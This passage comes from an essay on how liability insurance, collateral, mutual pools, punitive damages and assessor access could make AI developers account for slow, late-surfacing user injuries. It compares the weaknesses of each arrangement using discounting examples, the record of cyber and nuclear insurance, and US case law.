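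According to the article, insurance can also be expected to do little about injuries to a product's own users, since customers avoid products they know to be dangerous. That reasoning doesn't apply to the injured user in the running example, because users can't avoid a danger that takes five years to appear. In the economic models that Trout reviews, the less customers can tell about a product's safety, the further manufacturers fall short of the right level of care. For slow injuries, then, users need about as much help from insurers as outsiders do.

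### How delay shrinks a loss

A company that compares costs in different years discounts the later ones, because it could invest the money in the meantime. The size of the discount depends heavily on the return it expects. Three percent is a cautious return, and 10 percent is closer to what shareholders might want from a risky business.

| When a $1 billion loss falls due | Value in 2027 at 3 percent | Value in 2027 at 10 percent |
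|---|---|---|
| 2045, after 18 years | $587 million | $180 million |
| 2057, after 30 years | $412 million | $57 million |

Suppose a $100 million safeguard would prevent a $1 billion loss that is otherwise certain to occur in 2057. The developer should buy the safeguard at an annual discount rate of 3 percent, but not at 10 percent.

Discounting a future harm is fair if the developer sets aside the discounted amount and lets it grow until claimants need it. At 3 percent, a developer that invests $412 million will have the $1 billion after 30 years. At 10 percent, it would need to invest only $57 million, but it would have to earn that return every year and never spend the money on anything else. Nobody requires the developer to set the money aside, so it can use the higher rate to justify skipping the safeguard and then keep nothing for the victims.

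The developer may also not expect to still exist in 2045. If it has a 5 percent chance of failing each year, its chance of lasting from 2027 to 2045 is about 40 percent. That reduces the developer's expected present cost of the $1 billion loss from $180 million to about $71 million.

The people who make the decision will probably leave the company before it closes. Trout quotes John Downer, who studies catastrophic technologies, on how managers hold their posts for a few years and have to satisfy investors every quarter. An executive who approves the 2027 release and leaves in 2032 will have been gone for 13 years when the user sues. Insurance is supposed to help by turning the distant loss into a premium that the executive has to pay now. But an underwriter who underprices long-term cover also gets credit for this year's sales and leaves the claims to a successor.

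### Why repricing every year comes too late

Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, proposes compulsory liability insurance for frontier developers. Insurers would cover a developer's whole business for a year at a time and reassess it after any big change, such as a new training run or a decision to publish a model's weights. Weil offers this arrangement in reply to the objection that nobody can price a policy lasting several years on a technology that changes within months.

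Raising premiums at renewal suits risks that the developer can still reduce. If a model starts giving dangerous medical advice, a higher premium next year gives the developer a reason to fix it. But suppose researchers find signs in 2033 that a 2027 model causes slow psychological injury, and the insurer doubles its price. Withdrawing the model then would protect only people who had not yet used it.

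The threat of a higher premium could still influence a developer's original decision. Drivers are more careful partly because an accident raises next year's premium. But an AI developer may have changed insurers, dropped its cover or closed by the time anyone discovers the harm. Trout concludes that raising premiums after a bad record has limited effect on long-tail risks, because the claims come too long after the conduct that caused them. Making the developer bear part of each loss doesn't help either if the developer no longer exists.

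Occurrence cover doesn't solve this problem. In the running example, the policies that pay start in 2032, so the 2027 insurer has no reason to charge for the injury, and the later insurers set their prices after the release. Neither usual kind of policy makes the developer pay for the danger when the developer could most easily prevent it.

### What cyber insurers did and didn't do

In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. Officials hoped that insurers would find out which security measures worked and give discounts to companies that used them. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue that the market grew but did little to improve security.

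Cyber insurers relied mainly on long questionnaires, and most set prices by a company's revenue and industry. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login, even if it had forgotten to turn this on for some old accounts. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) adds that customers and brokers pressed insurers to keep their checks light. When ransomware claims jumped in 2019 and 2020, insurers were unprepared and doubled or tripled many premiums.

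The best-documented part of the argument is about what happens after an attack. For *Lessons Lost* (2023), a team including Woods, Böhme, Schwarcz and Wolff interviewed 69 people: 28 lawyers, 20 technical investigators, 16 people from the insurance industry and five others. They also recorded which investigators 24 insurers had approved. They presented their early findings at a public online workshop and dropped one of their 12 general claims after the audience objected.

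Researchers found that insurers often put a lawyer in charge of investigations. The lawyers frequently told investigators not to write formal reports or list the repairs a company needed, because a court might order the company to hand those documents over. They typically advised against giving written findings even to the insurer, so insurers were paying for investigations without learning much from them.

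The study provides stronger evidence about lawyers than about prices. Its interviews dealt mostly with how companies respond to attacks, and it relies on other research to claim that cyber insurance has done little to prevent them. Some workshop participants thought insurers had helped, for instance by agreeing contracts with investigators in advance to avoid negotiating during a crisis.

For late AI claims, legal advice to avoid written records could do more damage than crude pricing. If a developer hears in 2030 that some users seem unwell, and its lawyers tell staff not to write anything down, the team that builds the next model may never learn of the problem, and the claimant in 2045 loses some of the best evidence. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) accepts that insurers sometimes find lawyers a better investment than safety. Trout proposes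 requiring disclosure and making developers liable without proof of fault, so that they gain less by hiding evidence of carelessness.

### Where insurers have made things safer

Older kinds of insurance have a better record on safety. Fire insurers backed a testing laboratory in 1894, when electric wiring was new and buildings they insured were burning down. It became Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark is now on billions of products. Insurers also built the inspection systems behind boiler safety, according to Weil, and car insurers still pay for crash tests. Trout also cites workers' compensation. American states made employers liable for injuries at work in the 1910s, insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945.

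Machinery and working practices changed a lot in those years, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall was due to insurers. Studies that compare similar customers are more convincing. In one that Trout cites, American drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount were already safer than average, and became 30 percent safer still. But other research has found strong evidence of moral hazard in car insurance. Studies of pollution are also divided. Insurance seems to have reduced large oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, but it may sometimes have made small, frequent pollution worse.

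Nearly all the successes involve harm that appears at once. When a boiler explodes, the insurer learns that something was wrong with it, and an inspector can look for the same fault in other boilers. Asbestos did not cause visible harm at once, and decades of insurance did not get the manufacturers in the Borel case to test its effects on workers.

Insurers can sometimes price a danger with very little data if they know what it is. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers expected about one serious incident in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, while a government report estimated one in every 20,000. According to Trout, only the insurers' figure was of the right order of magnitude. But the insurers knew they were covering reactor accidents. Trout acknowledges that insurers do much worse with dangers nobody has thought of, such as the attacks of September 2001. A psychological injury that researchers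 first describe in 2038 would be a danger of this kind.

### What outside assessors could add

The main reply to Schwarcz and Wolff is that cyber insurers used to lack a good way to check what customers told them but are now getting one. Trout reports that insurers have begun to scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed on some controls to require. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' worries about cyberattacks with making multi-factor authentication standard. AI models are also fairly cheap to test, because an assessor can attack a copy and see how it fails, which nobody can do with a nuclear reactor.

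Some developers now give outside evaluators internal access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI described agreements with METR and three other assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

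This is much better evidence than a questionnaire, and an assessor can gather some of it before release, when the price of insurance can still affect what the developer does. An insurer that read only the published reports would miss whatever the developer had removed, so it would need the right to see the full versions. A bigger problem is that an assessor can find out in a few weeks whether a thief could steal the model's weights, but not whether years of use will injure anyone.

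Who hires the assessor also matters. In July 2026 members of the House of Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would make the largest developers hire licensed verification organisations. Connecticut has passed a law letting the state approve up to five such organisations, whose certificates would help a company in court. Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own assessors, as banks did with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crisis. Weil wants insurers to commission the assessments instead, because they lose money if a safety rating is wrong.

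For harm that surfaces late, an insurer has more at stake than a paid auditor only if it will still owe the claim. A claims-made insurer that expects to leave the market before 2045 does not expect to pay for harm that surfaces then. Assessors and insurers may also have close ties. Rajiv Dattani, for example, co-founded AIUC, which sells AI insurance, and sits on the board of METR, where he used to be chief operating officer, according to *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist. His experience at METR should help AIUC understand METR's tests, but a regulator would want to know about the connection before METR's findings affected AIUC's prices.

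The nuclear power industry ties insurance to certification. A plant's owner must belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, to buy insurance from the industry's mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. The inspections affect the premium. Trout considers this an unusually successful case of an industry policing itself.

American reactor owners set up the institute and the mutual only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, even though they had been liable for a share of one another's accidents since 1975. They owed nothing under the earlier duty until an accident happened, whereas the mutual charged premiums in advance. AI developers could go much longer without such a shock if the harm is slow and scattered.

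### Charging for near misses

Another way to deal with delay, proposed by Weil, is for courts to make a developer pay punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, when a small accident could easily have been a catastrophe. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains that once a company faces enough damages to bankrupt it, it has no financial reason to care whether the harm gets worse. A court therefore has to charge it for the worst risks before they materialise, while it can still pay.

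Suppose a careless practice has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a $10 million accident and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $100 million, which the developer can ignore because it could never pay $1 trillion. If the small accident happens, a court orders the developer to pay $10 million in compensation and $1 billion in punitive damages. The expected cost of the punitive damages is also $100 million, so the developer has as much reason to change the practice as if it could pay for the catastrophe.

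American law stands in the way at several points:

- Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. Ordinary carelessness doesn't qualify, and neither does a defect that nobody could have foreseen.
- In State Farm v. Campbell (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. That would limit the punitive damages in the example to about $90 million.
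- In Philip Morris v. Williams (2007), the court ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people who aren't part of the lawsuit. Nearly all the potential victims of an AI catastrophe would be in that position.

The other side has some support. In TXO v. Alliance Resources (1993), the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on actual damages of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm. A legislature could also change the rule on recklessness, though not the constitutional limits. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of the law review article behind the proposal, Weil calls these prescriptions much more controversial than the article's account of existing law.

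The calculation would be hard to defend in court. If one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in a million, the right award is $1 billion by the first estimate and $10 million by the second. Some states, including California, also don't allow insurers to pay punitive damages, so a small developer might go bankrupt before paying most of the award.

Weil accepts that the idea works only for disasters that tend to follow smaller and more likely accidents. Slow injuries may give no such warning. The nearest equivalent would be an early lawsuit. If one user fell ill in 2028 and won in 2030, the court could add a sum to the award for others who might fall ill later, and the developer would pay it 15 years before the 2045 claim. But the money would normally go to the first claimant, leaving the developer with less to pay the rest.

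### Comparing the arrangements

An arrangement makes developers careful about late harm only if the developer pays more for a riskier model, someone who can observe the risk sets that price before release, and whoever promised to pay for the harm still exists in 2045.

| Arrangement | Does the developer pay for added risk? | Is the price set before release? | Can the risk be observed? | Will the payer exist in 2045? |
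|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims-made policy | Partly, one year at a time | No, it changes every year | Partly, through questionnaires and tests | Only if the developer still buys cover |
| Captive | Yes, while the parent is solvent | Only if a regulator requires early funding | Yes, but the parent controls the captive | Only if the money stays in it |
| Collateral | Yes, if the amount follows the risk | Yes, if due at release | Poorly, because a regulator has to estimate it | Yes, up to the amount held |
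| Catastrophe bond | Yes, for harm during its term | Only for the first bond | Partly, through published tests | Only if a later bond covers the old model |
| Mutual pool | Yes, if premiums differ between members | Yes, if it reviews each new model | Best, because members know the technology | Probably, if it has built up a fund |
| Free backstop | No | No | Nobody needs to look | Yes, if lawmakers keep renewing it |
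| Priced backstop | Yes, if the fee follows the risk | Yes | Partly, through expert surveys | Yes |

Captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they cover, are better for incentives than their critics suggest. They create little moral hazard because the group still loses its own money. A captive therefore leaves the developer about as careful as it was before, which is a problem only if the developer was not careful enough already. Trout objects that captives put no independent check on the parent's decisions, and would not let them satisfy an insurance requirement.

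A trust fund that returns unused collateral is a weak reward for safety because the refund comes late. Suppose a developer deposits $416 million in 2027 so that $1 billion will be ready in 2045. If it makes the model safer and halves the claims, it gets back $500 million in 2045, which is worth only $90 million in 2027 at a 10 percent discount rate. If a regulator instead halved the deposit at the start, the developer would save $208 million immediately. The reward for safety should therefore be a smaller deposit, although this requires judging a model's risk before release, which is difficult.

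A mutual has the best chance of judging that risk, since its members employ the engineers who understand the models. But the members might share blind spots, and the law could give them a reason to keep standards low. Under a negligence rule, courts tend to compare a company with the rest of its industry. Trout points out that a single insurer covering every developer could reduce its claims by discouraging any of them from raising the standard. Liability without fault would remove that incentive.

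Trout's preferred law would require the few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of insurance against named catastrophes, from a highly rated insurer that isn't a captive. Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to sell much more than $500 million of cover, which would give developers a strong reason to form a mutual. But Trout's article defines catastrophic risks as acute as well as large, which excludes an injury that develops over ten years. Unless lawmakers added slow injuries to the list of named catastrophes, a mutual set up under such a law might do a great deal to prevent an AI-run cyberattack but pay nothing to the claimant in 2045.

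A priced backstop does best on the table's two questions about time, but its weakness is that officials may not be able to tell a safe model from a dangerous one. If they can't, they will have to charge the same fee for both, like the fixed tax per barrel that finances America's oil spill fund. Trout expects funds of that kind to create the worst moral hazard of any insurance, because a careful company pays as much as a careless one.

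Even a crude fee can discourage a developer from spreading an untested product too widely. Trout makes this argument about insurance premiums, which usually rise with the size of a business even when the insurer knows little about its safety. Officials in 2027 may not know whether long use of a model harms people, but they can count its users. With a per-user fee, exposing 100 million people to the model would cost 100 times as much as exposing one million, so the developer could save money by starting with the smaller group and studying it before expanding.
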